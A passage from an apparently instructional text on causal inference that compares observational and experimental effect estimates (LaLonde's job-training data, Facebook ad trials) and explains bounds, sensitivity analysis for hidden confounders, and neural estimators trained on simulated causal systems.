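| Average age | 25 | 24 | 33 | 35 |
| Married | 17% | 16% | 71% | 87% |
| Average earnings in 1975 | $3,070 | $3,030 | $13,650 | $19,060 |

Training raised men's 1978 earnings by about $886 relative to the randomised controls, and all seven of LaLonde's regressions gave similar figures. With the survey groups as controls instead, the same regressions gave widely varying estimates, many large and negative. He concluded that estimates from such methods could contain large errors of unknown size.

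In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a more hopeful conclusion. They compared the 185 trainees with recorded earnings for 1974 only with survey members who had similar propensities. Their estimates came close to the experimental benchmark for those trainees, $1,794.

Imbens and Xu reanalysed these data with modern methods, including some based on machine learning. Once they restricted the sample so that trainees and comparison men overlapped, the methods gave similar estimates. All the methods estimate the same adjusted difference, so their agreement is not evidence of ignorability. To probe ignorability, Imbens and Xu ran what economists call a placebo test, using earnings from before the programme as a negative-control outcome. Training can't have affected those earnings, but the placebo estimates generally did not support ignorability. An estimate can therefore be close to the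 experimental benchmark even when ignorability looks doubtful, and without the experiment nobody would know it was close.

*A joint test of unconfoundedness and common trends* (2024) reports a seemingly more favourable result on LaLonde's data. The test did not reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that ignorability and common trends both hold. Common trends means that, without training, the earnings of similar men in the two groups would have changed by the same average amount. The estimated gain in annual earnings was roughly $1,500 to $3,000. This doesn't cancel out the placebo results, because failing to reject shows only that this test found no clear conflict.

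### Advertising trials on Facebook

LaLonde's comparison groups came from different surveys and had few covariates. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, had far richer data from 663 randomised advertising experiments on Facebook in the United States, with a median of 7.3 million users each. In every experiment, Facebook kept a random control group from seeing the advertisement. Some users in the test group never saw it either, because something else won the platform's auction.

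For the observational estimates, Gordon and colleagues ignored the control group and compared exposed with unexposed users in the test group. They adjusted for more than 5,000 features, including past purchases and the platform's own predictions of how each user would respond. They used two methods. One compared users with similar propensities. The other, double machine learning, fits flexible models of both the propensity and the outcome and combines them so that small errors in either have little effect on the estimate.

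The table gives the median lift, which is the percentage by which the advertisement increased an outcome among the people who saw it.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning's median lift estimates were about three times the experimental figure for the early and middle steps, and almost five times for the late ones. Gordon and colleagues attribute the error more to the data than to the models. Whether a user sees an advertisement depends on details of each auction that the platform doesn't store. Those details are the hidden U, and a better estimator of P(y|x,z) can't supply them. The error was smaller for campaigns aimed at new customers than for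 those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser.

### Bounds that need no assumption about confounding

If we can't establish ignorability, we can still work out how wrong conditioning could be. We split the population by the treatment that people actually had:

P(y|do(x)) = P(Y_x = y, X = x) + P(Y_x = y, X ≠ x)

By consistency, the first term is P(x,y), which we observe. The second is unknown, but it lies between 0 and P(X ≠ x) = 1 − P(x). Therefore

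P(x,y) ≤ P(y|do(x)) ≤ P(x,y) + 1 − P(x)

In the drug data at the start of this section, P(x,y), the share of patients who took the drug and recovered, is 0.4, so between 40% and 90% of patients would recover if everybody took the drug. Between 10% and 60% would recover if nobody did. The drug's effect is therefore between −0.2 and +0.8. It would be −0.2 if every taker would have recovered without the drug and no non-taker would have recovered with it.

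For a treatment with two values, this range for the effect always has width 1 and includes zero. So without an assumption about why people were treated, or about how treatment works, observational data never determine even the sign of an effect. Assumptions narrow the range. If the drug harms nobody, for example, the effect is between 0 and 0.8.

### Limiting the strength of a hidden cause

We can get tighter bounds if we are willing to limit how strong the hidden confounder is. Suppose U would be a valid adjustment set if we could measure it. The earlier covariance formula for the gap and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then give

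|P(y|x) − P(y|do(x))| ≤ SD[P(y|x,U)] × SD[P(x|U)] / P(x)

If the recovery rate and the propensity each vary with U with a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap in the drug data is at most 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.02, and P(recovery|do(drug)) is between 0.78 and 0.82. If U is the form of the illness, as in the model where the drug does nothing, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3 and the bound is 0.30, which equals the difference between 0.8 and 0.5. The inequality is useful only if we have some reason to limit the standard deviations, because with their largest possible values it is weaker than the assumption-free bound.

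A sensitivity analysis turns this reasoning into a routine calculation. One in current use, which Victor Chernozhukov, Carlos Cinelli and others developed for machine-learning estimators, bounds the omitted-variable bias, meaning the error in the average effect from leaving out U. For a treatment with two values,

bias² ≤ V × W × R_Y × G

- V is the average squared error when we predict Y from X and the measured covariates Z as well as possible.
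- W is the average of 1/(π(1 − π)), where π is the propensity given Z.
- R_Y is the share of V that we would remove by also using U.
- G is the proportion by which W would rise if we computed the propensities from Z and U together. Software usually asks for R_X = G/(1 + G), which lies between 0 and 1.

The formula again comes from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the error in the outcome predictions and the error in the propensity weights. V and W can be computed from the fitted models, but the analyst has to supply R_Y and R_X.

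Suppose nobody had recorded gender in the earlier example with 700 patients, where the recovery rate was 4.6 percentage points lower among drug takers than among the others. The counts give V = 0.158 and W = 4. If R_Y and R_X are equal, 5.6% each is enough to explain away the whole difference. For the 1,000 patients at the start of this section, the corresponding value is 52%.

We can also check what gender would have done. It has R_Y = 0.042 and G = 0.377 (so R_X = 0.27), and the bound is

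√(0.158 × 4 × 0.042 × 0.377) = 0.10

The true effect could therefore be as high as +0.054, and adjusting for gender gives almost exactly that. Gender explains very little of the variation in recovery, but it is strongly related to who takes the drug, and the product of these two associations is enough to reverse the sign of the estimated effect.

Analysts often judge how strong a hidden covariate could plausibly be by leaving out each measured covariate in turn and calculating its R_Y and R_X. If even the strongest is far too weak to overturn the result, a hidden covariate would have to be much stronger than any measured one to do so. This argument relies on experience and can fail. In the Facebook data, a researcher could have compared the hidden auction details with thousands of recorded features and still have underestimated them.

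Unlike the tests above, sensitivity analysis does not look for evidence of confounding. Karlsson and Krijthe point out in their 2025 paper that we can always carry out a sensitivity analysis, whereas a test requires an assumption with observable consequences.

### Estimators trained on simulated systems

Do-PFN and CausalPFN, both from 2025, are neural networks that take a whole dataset as input and return an estimated effect without further fitting. They were trained on many simulated causal systems whose true effects are known. This training pushes the network's estimate towards an average of the true effects across the simulated systems that could have produced the dataset, weighted by how often each system occurs in the simulations.

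The assumption about confounding is therefore built into the simulator. For the 1,000 patients, the answer is 0.60 if every simulated system is free of hidden confounders. If the simulator also generates systems in which the drug does nothing, and these account for half of the simulated datasets that look like this one, the average is 0.30. If they account for nine tenths, it is 0.06. More patients would not move the answer towards the truth, because both kinds of system fit the data equally well at any sample size.

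CausalPFN was trained on simulated systems that satisfy ignorability given the measured covariates. It saves users from choosing and tuning an adjustment method, but they still have to justify ignorability, as with any other method. Do-PFN was trained on a wider range of causal graphs, including some with hidden common causes, and the user does not have to supply a graph. Its predictions can therefore be spread out when the data don't determine the effect, but the spread depends on how common and how strong hidden causes were in the simulations. A later framework, CausalFM, uses different simulators for different sets of assumptions, such as those of the backdoor and front-door formulas, so the user chooses the assumptions by choosing the model.

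Good scores on benchmarks with simulated outcomes don't show whether such a network can handle confounding, because the benchmarks' designers usually make ignorability hold. In the Facebook experiments, a network trained only on unconfounded systems would have lacked the same auction records that double machine learning lacked.
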